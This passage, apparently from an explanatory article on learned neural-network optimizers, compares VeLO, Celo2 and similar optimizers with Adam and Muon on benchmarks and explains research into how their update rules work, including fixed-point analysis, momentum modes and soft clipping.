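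The 12 test tasks used two small language models, BERT-Tiny (4.4 million parameters) and GPT-Tiny (6.9 million); an image transformer (4.8 million); and nine small networks that classify documents in a citation graph. The learned optimizers ran without tuning for these tasks. The hand-designed optimizers ran with settings chosen for each task, and Adam also ran with its recommended defaults.

| Optimizer | BERT-Tiny loss | GPT-Tiny loss | Image accuracy | Mean graph accuracy | Average gain over default Adam |
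|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination optimizer | 3.46 | 4.28 | 31.2% | 76.4% | +5.3% |
| VeLO | 3.85 | 4.23 | 35.2% | 75.4% | +4.5% |
| µLO | 3.81 | 4.54 | 20.5% | 76.4% | +0.4% |
| Celo2 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 15.9% | 74.5% | −6.0% |
| Adam, default | 3.78 | 4.29 | 25.4% | 73.8% | 0 |
| Adam, tuned | 3.64 | 4.27 | 32.4% | 74.2% | +2.9% |
| AdamW, tuned | 3.78 | 4.31 | 33.5% | 74.3% | +2.8% |
| Momentum, tuned | 4.12 | 4.44 | 32.7% | 76.2% | +3.7% |

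On the two language models, BERT-Tiny and GPT-Tiny, Adam updated the embeddings and the output layer, and the recombination optimizer updated the rest. When the recombination optimizer updated every parameter, its loss was 3.76 on BERT-Tiny, only marginally better than default Adam, and 4.33 on GPT-Tiny, slightly worse than default Adam.

The table's results for VeLO favor it in the dispute with Rezk and colleagues. Without tuning, it had the best mean result of any optimizer in the table on GPT-Tiny and on the image transformer, although its lead over the tuned baselines was within the spread between runs. Both models are small enough to fall well within the range of VeLO's meta-training, so one would expect it to do well on them.

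Celo2's poor results are harder to interpret because it is designed for a tuned learning rate, and this comparison used fixed ones. On the image and graph tasks the rate was 0.001, about 20 times the best value for the image transformer in Celo2's own tests (0.000046). That transformer was larger, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the higher rate may well explain the accuracy of 16%. The comparison does show that Celo2 is a poor choice for someone who won't tune it.

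The hand-designed optimizers were also at a disadvantage because they ran without the decaying learning-rate schedules that practitioners normally use. Nine of the 12 tasks are closely related graph problems with 60 to 140 labelled training examples each, and they dominate the average in the last column. The comparison did not include Muon.

On BERT-Base, which has 109.5 million parameters, the new optimizer and Adam both reached a loss of 7.410 after 100,000 steps. BERT-Tiny, a much smaller model of the same kind, reached 3.46. The high loss on BERT-Base suggests that neither optimizer got the model to learn much, so the tie can't show that the new optimizer works at that size.

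The compute figures are more persuasive. Finding AdamW's settings for the image transformer took 17 runs and 7.52 GPU-hours, 8.6 times as long as meta-training the recombination optimizer once. AdamW finished 2.3 percentage points ahead, but it needs a new search for each new task.

### Against well-tuned AdamW and Muon

For large language models, Muon has replaced Adam as the standard to beat. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) directly compares AdamW and Muon in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. With about 20 tokens of text per parameter, as a common rule of thumb recommends, AdamW reached a loss of 2.943 and Muon 2.895. With eight times as much text, the losses were 2.801 and 2.738. *Celo2* gives the closest test of a learned rule against Muon, on a 124-million-parameter model of the GPT-2 type.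 The team tried ten learning rates for Muon and seven for Celo2, and the final losses were 3.35636 for Muon and 3.36785 for Celo2. A version of Celo2 that scaled its updates by 0.2, as Muon did in this test, reached 3.35588.

That last version differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the output of Celo2's learned network instead of a running average of the gradient. The learned part therefore improved the final loss by about 0.0005. In the other study, replacing AdamW with Muon improved it by about 0.05, roughly a hundred times as much. The two experiments used different models, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that most of the recent progress came from an idea that people worked out by hand. Celo2 did have a lower loss than Muon for most of the run, which would matter to someone who stopped early.

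Meta-training with ELO doesn't change these results much. Huang and colleagues report that Celo2 trained this way is competitive with Muon on language models of different sizes, but Muon still reached the lowest loss at 1.3 billion parameters. Measured in training steps, the best learned optimizers now beat well-tuned AdamW on most published tests, roughly tie with Muon on small language models, and trail Muon on the largest one tried.

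Celo2's lead over AdamW is smaller in wall-clock time because each training step takes about 1.3 times as long as with Adam. Celo2 therefore has to finish in 23% fewer steps to match Adam's training time. Nearly all of the extra time goes to orthogonalization, which Muon also needs. The version of Celo2 without orthogonalization is as fast as Adam but reaches higher losses. VeLO's overhead depends on the task. Rezk and colleagues found that its steps took 39% longer than NAdamW's on Criteo and 18% longer than momentum's on ImageNet, with almost no difference on the other two tasks.

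Learned optimizers compare worst on memory. AdamW stores two numbers for each parameter, and Muon stores one for each parameter in the matrices it handles. Celo2 stores four (three averages of the gradient and one of its square), plus some much smaller summaries of rows and columns. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters at four bytes per number, Celo2 needs about 21 gigabytes, AdamW 10 and Muon 5. The recombination optimizer stores one number per parameter for each stretch of time, or 18 in its longest runs of 250,000 steps. Limiting it to six hardly changed its results on the main test tasks, but that is still three times as many as AdamW stores.

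Hand-designed rules are also improving. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) tests two modified versions of Muon that adjust for the noise in the gradient before orthogonalizing it, and both beat the original on language models of several sizes. One of them adds no new settings. A learned optimizer that catches up with today's Muon may therefore still be behind newer hand-designed rules.

There is no sign that anyone trains frontier models with a learned optimizer. When their developers have changed optimizers, they have moved from one hand-designed rule to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek-V4, among the models pretrained with Muon, and cites a claim that Muon needs about half as many steps as AdamW to reach the same loss. The largest model successfully trained with a learned optimizer in this literature has 1.3 billion parameters,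 and Celo2's developers hope their work will eventually be used to train foundation models. A lab that switched today would need up to four times Muon's optimizer memory and would rely on an update rule its engineers can't interpret, and at 1.3 billion parameters the learned optimizer has so far performed worse.

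## Why is it hard to tell what a learned optimizer is doing?

VeLO's code and weights are public, so anyone can calculate its next update exactly. Even so, Metz and colleagues write that it is currently difficult to understand what the optimizer is doing. The 2016 LSTM optimizer is smaller, with only 5,141 weights, but nobody could tell from reading them that it would fail on ReLU networks.

### Description, mechanism and prediction

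People who ask what an optimizer is doing may want a description of its behavior, for example that its steps start large and shrink later. Others may want the mechanism, the computation that produces the behavior. Steps might shrink because the network receives a step count, or because a number in its state slowly decays. Others may want to predict which tasks the optimizer will fail on.

We can work out much of Adam's behavior from its formula. For example, its steps will usually be about the size of the learning rate α, and a parameter whose gradient keeps changing sign will barely move.

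People can often describe a learned optimizer's behavior, predict it or explain it, but not all three. Andrychowicz and colleagues could describe their optimizer's updates, but they discovered only by testing it that it failed on ReLU networks. VeLO's decline at around 500 million parameters helps people predict when it will perform poorly, although no one has explained the mechanism.

Zheng and colleagues define the interpretability of a learned optimizer as how well its behavior fits existing knowledge about optimization, or how well practitioners can understand it. This is mainly a standard for descriptions of an optimizer's behavior. An optimizer whose updates resemble momentum would meet it even if its internal computation were quite different or the resemblance ended on the next task. The first half of the definition also favors familiar rules, since a better but new method would fit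 existing knowledge poorly until someone explained it. The definition suits the team's goal of replacing trained networks with formulas that people can read.

### Two stored numbers against eighty

Andrychowicz and colleagues call visualizing optimizers inherently difficult because each update depends on the full history of the run. Adam's updates do too, but Adam compresses each parameter's history into two numbers, m and v, by a known formula. With β₁ = 0.9, a gradient from k steps ago has weight 0.1 × 0.9^k in the average m, which is 0.035 after ten steps and 0.0005 after fifty. Given m, v and the step number, earlier gradients have no effect on the update.

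Adam stores two numbers per parameter, m and v, so charting its update against the current gradient for ten values of each takes 100 charts. The LSTM optimizer stores 80 numbers per parameter, so the same exercise would take 10^80 charts. Methods that look inside learned optimizers depend on most of those states never occurring in practice.

In an LSTM, an old gradient also has no fixed weight, because the gates change from step to step. The same optimizer can therefore have a long memory in one run and a short one in another. Debnath (2026), in *JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer*, reports something similar for a gradient-free optimizer, which proposes new settings based on earlier ones and their scores. Debnath disabled parts of the trained model and found that the amount of history it needed depended on the task as well as the design.

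Some newer designs limit this problem. The optimizer from *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* has a memory of known length, and each number it stores is a plain average of gradients, though a trained network still determines how to combine them.

### A rule without a derivation

People derived parts of Adam from principles that anyone can check. For example, Adam corrects the average m by dividing it by 1 − β₁^t because, if the gradient stays at g, m equals (1 − β₁^t)g after t steps, and the division gives back exactly g.

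Critics can also check a derivation. Adam's original paper included a proof of convergence for convex problems. In 2018, Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in the proof and gave a simple problem where Adam moves the wrong way. In a version of their example, the gradients repeat the pattern 3, −1, −1. Their average is positive, so the parameter should decrease. But with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, the large gradient inflates the number that Adam divides it by. The three steps are about −1.05α, +0.76α and +0.97α, so the parameter rises by 0.68α in each cycle.

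Training sets a learned optimizer's weights to values that give a low meta-loss on the practice tasks, so there is no reasoning behind them to check for mistakes. According to Zheng and colleagues, an explicit formula is easier to explain, analyze, troubleshoot and prove things about than a trained network.

Hand-designed rules aren't fully understood either. No proof explains why Adam works so well on deep networks, and practitioners kept using it after 2018 because it usually worked. Metz and colleagues call learned optimizers "even more inscrutable" than hand-designed ones, which implies that those are already somewhat inscrutable.

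### Weights without labels

Adam's constants have separate, known effects. Raising β₁ gives past gradients more weight in m, and raising α makes every step larger. No single weight in the LSTM optimizer has a role like this. The 20 units of a layer can be put in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, each giving a different list of weights for exactly the same optimizer. A weight's position in the list therefore doesn't show what it does, which depends on how it works with the other weights.

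In designs that keep Adam-like averages, the stored numbers have known meanings, and the network that combines them can be tiny. The network of two four-unit layers that Metz, Freeman and colleagues introduced in 2022 has 197 weights, according to *Celo2*. VeLO also uses a network of that size, but its LSTM sets that network's weights anew for each tensor at each step, so anyone who wanted to read the rule would have to read a different one each time.

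*Adaptive Learning Guided by Bias-Noise-Alignment Diagnostics* (Samanta and Williamson, 2025) criticizes the "opaque internal states" of learned optimizers and proposes giving them more readable inputs. These measure whether the loss keeps drifting in one direction, how much it fluctuates, and whether successive gradients keep agreeing with the momentum. Such inputs would make it easier to study what an optimizer responds to, but the weights that turn them into updates would still need an explanation.

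### Failures that appear late

Each update changes θ and therefore the next gradient the optimizer receives, so small errors can build up. If an optimizer made a model's weights grow by 0.1% at every step, they would be about 11% larger after 100 steps, which is easy to miss, but about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps.

VeLO failed in this general way on a language model with 100 million parameters. Training diverged, and adding weight decay fixed it. Metz and colleagues suspect that the numbers inside the model grew out of control because the model was so much larger than the tasks VeLO was trained on.

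Other causes are hard to rule out. The software for these experiments processed the layers in a way that kept VeLO's LSTMs from exchanging information across layers, so VeLO ran without part of its design. In a separate test with the same restriction, VeLO trained a 300-million-parameter language model about as well as a tuned baseline, which suggests that the restriction alone doesn't cause divergence. But the two models differed in other ways, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

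When Adam diverges, people usually lower the learning rate α and try again, which often fixes the problem and gives a clue about what went wrong. VeLO's only setting is the planned number of training steps, so it has no learning rate to lower. Its developers estimate that it works well on 90–95% of the tasks they tried, and they say that understanding why it sometimes diverges on the others is crucial for wider use.

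### Following one pixel

The earliest attempt to observe a learned optimizer from the outside is in an appendix to the 2016 paper. Andrychowicz and colleagues followed one color channel of one pixel through a run of the LSTM they had trained for Neural Art. They recorded each update the LSTM made and calculated the updates that gradient descent and Adam would have made at the same points.

The LSTM's updates were larger than those of either hand-designed rule. They showed some form of momentum but were noisier than Adam's, which the paper says may indicate a shorter memory. Because the parameters followed the LSTM's updates, the comparison shows how Adam would respond to the gradients along the LSTM's path. Adam's own updates would have led to other points and other gradients.

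The second kind of plot shows the update function. At a chosen step, the team kept the gradient history fixed, varied the current gradient, and plotted the update each optimizer would make. On the first step, Adam's update is −α for any positive gradient and +α for any negative one, so the plot jumps at zero. Later in a run the curve is smoother and, with the default settings, levels off at about 3.2α on either side, because a very large gradient also increases the number Adam divides by.

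The LSTM's curve often had a similar step-like shape. Sometimes the step went the opposite way, with larger gradients producing larger updates. Since the optimizer adds its output to θ, a steeper uphill slope then pushed the parameter further uphill, or at least less far downhill. The paper calls this surprising and doesn't explain it. The reversed step may usefully correct earlier steps that went too far, or it may be harmless if that part of the curve lies at gradients that seldom occur. The plots cover a few pixels and 32 steps each, which is too little data to tell.

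### Changing what VeLO receives

Metz and colleagues had more ways to test VeLO because it receives several inputs that they could observe or change. One input is the fraction of the planned run completed so far. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one for various lengths between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. In each run, the loss fell sharply just before the planned end.

They also recorded the size of VeLO's steps for each tensor in three small models. The sizes differed by as much as six orders of magnitude, even between tensors in the same model, so one tensor's parameters might move by 0.01 per step while another's move by 0.00000001. None of the hand-designed optimizers they examined varied this much, and Adam's steps were fairly consistent across tensors and over time.

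The sizes also followed a schedule that nobody had programmed. They rose quickly at the start, fell quickly, rose slowly for much of the run, and fell again near the end. Practitioners often program the initial rise, called a warm-up, and the final decay, but the team had never seen the slow rise in the middle.

The final decay in step size probably explains the late drop in the loss, since smaller steps reduce the noise from the earlier, larger ones. A hand-written schedule has the same effect, but its user can look up when the decay begins.

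With VeLO, the user has to interpret the loss curve without that information. Meta-training rewarded only the final loss, so the loss may level off during a run and in extreme cases rise. A plateau therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training has stopped helping, and a user who sees the loss rising halfway through can't tell from the curve whether the run will recover or is starting to diverge. Stopping two runs early to compare the models is also unreliable, since most of the improvement may come at the end.

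On transformers with 32 to 512 units per layer, VeLO also took smaller steps for larger models, as people do when they tune a learning rate by hand. The difference in step size between the largest and smallest models grew in the middle of training, which the team had not seen in any hand-designed rule. These patterns would not have been enough to predict VeLO's instability on much larger models, where its steps would presumably have had to shrink further in the right way.

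The most informative experiment changed only one of VeLO's inputs. VeLO normally receives the training loss, but the team gave it the loss on held-out data instead while it trained an image classifier. Training went much as before until the model began to overfit and the held-out loss stopped improving. VeLO then took smaller steps, and the model overfitted less. This surprised the team because meta-training had never involved held-out data. The result is good evidence that the loss input influences VeLO's step sizes, which records of ordinary runs could not have established. However, the experiment used only one task, and the team believes, but did not separately test, that the smaller steps reduced the overfitting.

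They also recorded the output of VeLO's LSTM for every tensor at every step on about 100 small tasks, which gave 35 million data points. They plotted 800,000 of these with t-SNE, which places similar points close together. Points from similar tasks formed groups, and so did points from similar stages of training. This suggests that VeLO uses different rules for different problems and at different times, but the plot doesn't show what the rules are.

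### What a network's symmetries reveal

Many changes to a network's parameters leave its outputs the same, and each such symmetry constrains the gradient. In *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023) checked whether learned updates obey the same constraints.

A function's gradient is always perpendicular to any direction in which the function stays constant. For example, rotating the point (x, y) around the origin doesn't change f(x, y) = x² + y², so the slope of f in the direction of rotation, (−y, x), is zero. The gradient is (2x, 2y), and its dot product with that direction is −2xy + 2xy = 0.

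Softmax, the last stage of most classifiers, has such a symmetry. It turns a list of scores z into probabilities by the formula

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Adding the same number c to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by e^c, so the probabilities don't change. Each score includes an adjustable offset b_i, called a bias. Adding c to every bias therefore leaves the loss L unchanged:

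L(b_1 + c, …, b_n + c) = L(b_1, …, b_n)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on c. Taking the derivative of both sides with respect to c, at c = 0, gives

∂L/∂b_1 + ∂L/∂b_2 + … + ∂L/∂b_n = 0

The gradients of the biases always sum to zero. So do the gradients of the weights that connect any one input to all the scores, because adding the same constant to each of those weights shifts every score by the same amount.

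For example, suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. With the standard loss, the gradient for each bias is the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. This gives (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), which sums to zero. Gradient descent with α = 0.1 changes the biases by (−0.07, 0.08, −0.01), which also sums to zero. Adam's first step is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which breaks the constraint because it sums to −0.1. Sobotka and colleagues measure the violation by the size of such sums.

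They also tested two other symmetries. In a network with ReLU units, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. In a network with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's input to a standard spread, multiplying all the weights into a unit by a positive number also leaves the output unchanged. Each symmetry constrains the gradient in a different way.

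The team trained copies of the 2016 LSTM optimizer on small MNIST classifiers with 20 hidden units. The learned updates usually violated the constraints more than updates from gradient descent or Adam did. The violations were largest at the start of a run, when the loss was also falling fastest.

Among the conventional optimizers, Lion behaved most like the LSTM in this respect. Xiangning Chen and colleagues found Lion in 2023 by an automated search through small programs. It mixes the current gradient with its running average and keeps only the sign, so every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down. With ten classes, Lion's updates to the biases sum to zero only if five go up and five go down. Lion also violated the constraints strongly, but the violation built up gradually and peaked later than the LSTM's.

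### Does breaking the symmetry help?

Sobotka and colleagues then changed the meta-loss to penalize violations of the constraints. The stronger the penalty, the more slowly the resulting optimizer reduced the loss. The same happened on most architectures not used in meta-training. They also blended the updates of Lion and gradient descent in various proportions. Blends with more Lion violated the constraints more and trained networks faster. They conclude that the freedom to break the constraints is beneficial.

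A learned optimizer could benefit from moving between points that have the same loss but different gradients. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight w₁ and one outgoing weight w₂, and the loss is (w₁w₂ − 2)²/2. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the gradient is (−1, −1), with length 1.4. At w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.25, the loss is the same, but the gradient is (−0.25, −4), with length 4.0. Moving from the first point to the second would give the optimizer a steeper slope for its next step without changing the loss. Bo Zhao and colleagues proposed making such moves deliberately in 2022, calling the method symmetry teleportation, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that learned optimizers may do something related. *Improving Learning to Optimize Using Parameter Symmetries* (2025) builds on the idea by giving a learned optimizer these symmetry moves as an extra degree of freedom.

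This explanation doesn't work for softmax. Adding the same number to every bias changes neither the loss nor any later gradient, and the LSTM doesn't receive the parameter values, so the shift doesn't affect the rest of the run. The penalty slowed training with softmax too, so something else must have caused the slowdown.

A likely candidate is the penalty's restriction on a coordinatewise rule. Suppose the rule turns each parameter's gradient g into an update u(g), and the updates must sum to zero whenever the gradients do. Setting all the gradients to zero gives u(0) = 0. Gradients of a, −a and 0 then give u(−a) = −u(a), and gradients of a, b and −(a + b) give u(a + b) = u(a) + u(b). The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through zero, so the rule must be gradient descent. By the same argument, a rule that uses the whole gradient history can only be a fixed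 weighted sum of past gradients, which is a general form of momentum.

A strong penalty therefore pushes the LSTM towards momentum and away from anything that rescales or clips gradients. Rescaling and clipping are much of what separates Adam and Lion from gradient descent, so losing them could explain the slower training on its own. The blending experiment is ambiguous in the same way, because adding more Lion also makes the step sizes more equal. The violation may well be a side effect of treating large and small gradients differently, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the two.

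### Fewer outliers, more variation

The same team studied the noise in updates, which they defined as the difference between the update from a random batch of data and the update from the full dataset. They estimated how heavy the noise's tails were, meaning how often extreme values occur, with an index that equals 2 for a normal distribution and is smaller when extremes are more common.

The LSTM's updates had much lighter tails than the gradients it received, and generally lighter tails than Adam's or gradient descent's updates. By Sobotka and colleagues' measure, updates varied least from batch to batch for gradient descent, then Adam, then Lion, and most for the LSTM. The researchers interpret the learned optimizer as having a stabilizing effect by clipping extreme noise.

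Some of this effect may come from the design rather than from learning. They follow the setup of the 2016 paper, whose logarithmic input formula compresses any outlier before the LSTM receives it. The measure of variation also isn't adjusted for step size, so doubling every update would quadruple it. The LSTM took larger steps than the other optimizers at the beginning, which may partly explain its greater variation.

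The tail index of the noise might help predict when the LSTM will fail. The team had trained the LSTM on runs of 200 steps, and on two of the three kinds of network the loss began to rise after about step 500. The index fell in the same two cases and stayed steady in the third, where the loss didn't rise. To serve as a warning, the index would have to fall before the loss rises, and the paper reports only that the two go together. The index is also sensitive to the data, and rescaling the images in a different standard way lowered it by about 0.4.

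All these experiments used small networks on MNIST, and the measurements may differ for the models that people now train with VeLO or Celo2.

### Rules that look the same until they fail

A more general weakness of update records is that they cover only the gradients the optimizer received, which better measurements can't change. Consider two coordinatewise rules, one that changes θ by −0.1g and one that changes it by −0.1 tanh(g). For gradients smaller than 0.1 in magnitude, their updates differ by at most about 0.3%, so anyone who watched them train a network with gradients in that range would describe them as the same rule. On a network with a gradient of 10, the first would move the parameter by 1 and the second by 0.1, and training might remain stable with only one of them.

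An observer would likewise have learned little from the 2016 optimizer's practice runs on sigmoid networks about how it would respond to the larger gradients of ReLU networks. Choosing the inputs deliberately, as in the held-out-loss experiment on VeLO, works better than waiting for them to occur. With a recurrent optimizer, the experimenter has to choose the stored state as well as the gradient, because the same gradient can produce different updates from different states. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this for several trained optimizers by finding the states that don't change when the gradient is held constant, then studying how the optimizer responds near them.

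## What mechanisms have been found inside learned optimizers?

Researchers have mostly found known techniques: momentum, a soft form of gradient clipping, learning-rate schedules, and step sizes that shrink when gradients are large. Nearly all the evidence comes from one study of four small recurrent optimizers, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues published in 2020 and revised in 2021. The networks carry out some of these techniques in ways that no standard hand-designed optimizer does, and one network has a feature that nobody has been able to explain.

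### Four optimizers that receive only gradients

Each optimizer in the study was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM that keeps one list of numbers as its state instead of separate hidden and cell values. Like the 2016 optimizer, it is coordinatewise. At each step, the GRU receives one parameter's gradient g and nothing else. It works as follows:

h ← F(h, g) and then θ ← θ + w·h

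Here F is the GRU's state update, and w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state h. Meta-training sets both F and w. The GRU receives no step count, loss value or running average, so any momentum or schedule inside it must have come from meta-training.

The team trained optimizers on four tasks, kept the best one for each, and analyzed those four.

| Task | What the optimizer adjusts | Parameters | Gradients |
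|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | The solution θ of a random problem, with loss ½‖Aθ − b‖² | 5 | Exact |
| Rosenbrock function | A point (x, y) in a narrow, curved valley | 2 | Exact |
| Two moons | A classifier that separates two interlocking crescents of points | 8,577 | Exact |
| MNIST | A convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits | 82,250 | Noisy, from batches of 100 images |

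The team backpropagated through all 200 steps of every practice run to avoid truncation bias. Meta-training took 5,000 updates of φ, which ran in a few hours on one TPU core. The baselines were momentum, RMSProp and Adam, each using the best of 2,500 random settings per task. On 64 new test runs per task, the learned optimizer had the lowest average training loss on all four tasks.

This score rewards early progress. On linear regression, the learned optimizer won because its loss was lower in the early steps, though momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run. Even so, the learned optimizers beat well-tuned rules on the task they were trained for, so their advantage was worth explaining.

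### Reading the update function

The first tool is the update function, the curve that Andrychowicz and colleagues plotted for single pixels in 2016. Maheswaranathan and colleagues began by plotting it for known rules, to learn how each technique shapes the curve.

| Rule | Shape of the update function | What the state does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Straight line through zero, with slope −α | Nothing, as there is no state |
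| Gradient clipping | Straight line that levels off at a limit | Nothing, as there is no state |
| Momentum | Straight line | Moves the line up or down |
| RMSProp | Curve that levels off on both sides | Changes the slope |

For example, momentum with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 changes θ by −0.18 − 0.1g when its stored value is 2, and by 0.18 − 0.1g when it is −2. The stored value shifts the line relating the update to g without changing its slope. In RMSProp, the stored average of squared gradients does change the slope. With α = 0.1, the slope at zero gradient is about −0.105 when the average is 1 and about −0.0105 when it is 100.

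The team calls the curve's slope at zero gradient the effective learning rate. A change in this slope means the optimizer is adjusting its step size, while a change in the curve's height means it is using the direction of past gradients, as momentum does.

### Finding the states that stay put

The update function describes an optimizer in one state, and the second tool shows how that state changes. A fixed point is a state h* that doesn't change while the gradient stays at g*, so h* = F(h*, g*). The team found fixed points numerically, by searching for states that minimize ½‖F(h, g*) − h‖². According to *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), researchers typically start this search from states the network reaches in ordinary use. They then replace the network near each fixed point with a linear approximation, which is much easier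 to study. David Sussillo, who co-wrote the GRU study, had introduced this approach with Omri Barak in 2013 for networks trained on other simple tasks.

For example, suppose an optimizer has a single state number h and receives the gradient g. At each step, it updates the state by h ← tanh(0.9h + g) and changes the parameter θ by −0.1h. If the gradient stays at 0, the only fixed point is h = 0. Near zero, tanh hardly changes its input, so the rule is approximately h ← 0.9h + g, which is momentum with β = 0.9.

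The approximation fails far from the fixed point. If the gradient stays at 1, true momentum's state rises to 10, but this optimizer's state stops at 0.95 because tanh can't exceed 1.

### Why the result is momentum with several timescales

The same argument works for a state with N numbers. Let J be the Jacobian of F, a table with N rows and N columns. The entry in row i and column j measures how much the new value of number i changes when the old value of number j rises slightly. Let b be the list of changes that a small increase in the gradient causes. Near a fixed point h* for zero gradient,

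new h − h* ≈ J(h − h*) + b g

J mixes the N numbers together, so the equation is hard to read as it stands. Certain weighted sums of the numbers avoid the mixing. A left eigenvector of J is a list of weights u for which uᵀJ = βuᵀ, where β is a single number called the eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides of the equation by uᵀ, and writing d for uᵀ(h − h*), gives

new d ≈ βd + αg, where α = uᵀb

This is the state update for momentum, with the eigenvalue as the momentum constant and α as a learning rate. A Jacobian with N rows normally has N eigenvectors, so the state splits into N such sums, called modes, which don't affect one another. The parameter change is a weighted sum of the modes. Near a fixed point, the optimizer therefore behaves like N momentum rules added together, each with its own timescale.

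The paper's appendix has a sign error in this derivation. Equation 5 is written in terms of v = uᵀh instead of the difference from the fixed point, and gives the new v as v* + β(v + v*) + αg, where v* = uᵀh*. The linear approximation requires v* + β(v − v*) + αg. At the fixed point, where v = v* and g = 0, the new v should equal v*, but the printed equation gives v* + 2βv*. The error changes only an additive constant, from (1 − β)v* to (1 + β)v*, so the link to momentum still holds.

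Two modes with α = 1 and eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5 show what the timescales do.

| Gradients received | Mode with β = 0.9 | Mode with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, for one step | 1 | 1 |
| 1, for two steps | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1, for five steps | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 1, for a very long time | 10 | 2 |
| The same, then 0 for ten steps | 3.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 and −1 in turn, for a very long time | ±0.53 | ±0.67 |

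A constant gradient accumulates to 1/(1 − β) times its size, which is 10 for the slow mode and 2 for the fast one. The slow mode therefore builds up much more speed when successive gradients point the same way, but it keeps pushing the parameter long after the gradient is gone, while the fast mode's push fades almost at once. In 2018, James Lucas and colleagues proposed aggregated momentum, a hand-designed optimizer of this kind in which the faster modes damp the overshooting of the slower ones.

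The paper takes the magnitude of each eigenvalue as its timescale, which is exact for positive eigenvalues. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, whose modes oscillate as they fade. An ordinary momentum state does not oscillate this way, so the comparison with momentum is looser for these modes.

The derivation alone doesn't show that meta-training discovered momentum, because any smooth recurrent network has this form near a stable fixed point, even with random weights. The answer depends on whether the trained optimizers operate near such a point and which of their modes contribute most to the updates.

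### Momentum, rediscovered with its settings

On the three tasks with exact gradients, the optimizer's states for all the test problems converged to a single fixed point over the course of a run. Near that point, the state changed most slowly along a line. Shifting the state along this line moved the update function up or down, as changing momentum's stored value does. Only one or two modes seemed to account for this behavior on each task, and on the Rosenbrock function a single mode dominated.

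The most convincing evidence comes from an optimizer trained less thoroughly on linear regression. It performed exactly as well as tuned momentum. One direction explained nearly all the variation in its state, and one eigenvalue stood apart from the rest. Converting the corresponding mode into a momentum constant and a learning rate gave values that matched the best settings for momentum on this set of problems.

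Those settings also follow from theory. If the curvature of a quadratic function ranges from μ to L, the classical choice for momentum is

α = 4/(√L + √μ)² and β = ((√L − √μ)/(√L + √μ))²

With curvatures from 1 to 25, for example, α is 0.11 and β is 0.44. The team derived the best values for its own problems and tracked the main mode through meta-training. As gradient descent updated φ, the mode's learning rate and momentum constant moved towards those values, so meta-training had found both a known algorithm and the right constants for it.

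The single mode behaved almost exactly like the full optimizer when run without the rest of the network. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between curves, because it shows that the rest of the network contributed almost nothing. With further meta-training, the optimizer eventually beat momentum, so the fully trained version must do something more than momentum.

### Soft clipping

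The trained optimizers also limit the effect of large gradients. Their update functions are nearly linear for small gradients and level off for large ones, which has much the same effect as clipping the gradient. The one-number optimizer above does this too. From h = 0, its update is −0.1 tanh(g), which never exceeds 0.1 in size. The team plotted the effect for the trained optimizers in their starting states and found similar limits throughout the states they visited.

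The effect of clipping depends on the gradients that a task produces, so the team compared each update function with the distribution of gradients in its task. On linear regression, nearly all the gradients fell in the straight part of the function, so the optimizer hardly clipped. On the Rosenbrock function, a small but significant share fell in the flat part, where clipping occurs.

The Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², shows why clipping could help. Its minimum is at (1, 1), and the runs started at points with x between −2 and 2 and y between −1 and 3. The gradient is (−4,006, −1,000) at the corner (−2, −1) but only (−2, 0) at (0, 0), on the valley floor. With a learning rate of 0.001, gradient descent would move x by only 0.002 on the valley floor but by 4 at the corner, the full width of the starting region. The team's tentative explanation, which is plausible, is that clipping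 lets the optimizer use a large learning rate in the valley without diverging when a step lands on the steep slopes outside it.

### Schedules that run without any input

A recurrent optimizer's state can change even when the gradient is zero. The optimizers trained on linear regression and MNIST use this to change their learning rate over time. With every gradient set to zero, the effective learning rate rose and then fell as the state moved from its starting value to the point where it settled. This resembles the warm-up and decay that people often program by hand. The other two optimizers had no clear schedule.

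A small example shows how this can work without moving the parameter. Suppose the state has two numbers, a and b, with b starting at 1, and the optimizer follows

a ← (0.02 + 0.08b)g, then b ← 0.95b, then θ ← θ − a

When g = 0, a is also 0 and the parameter doesn't change, but b still shrinks by 5% at every step, so the step size falls from 0.1 to about 0.024 after 60 steps. The value of b therefore indicates how many steps have passed. In the trained optimizers, the state likewise moves in directions orthogonal to the weights w, which changes the response to future gradients without changing θ itself.

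The clock always runs at the same speed, because this kind of optimizer doesn't receive the run's length as an input. An optimizer that learned to reduce its steps over 200-step runs would presumably do so just as early in a run of 10,000 steps. The measurements also describe a run with no gradients. In a real run, gradients change the state's path, so the actual learning rates combine the schedule with other effects.

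### A learning rate that depends on the gradient

To study these other effects, the team repeated the search for fixed points with the gradient held at various nonzero values. On the three tasks with exact gradients, each value had one fixed point. These points formed an S-shaped curve, with large positive gradients at one end, large negative gradients at the other and the resting state for zero gradient in the middle. If a gradient stays large for several steps, the state moves towards the matching end of the curve. When the gradient fades, the state returns to the middle.

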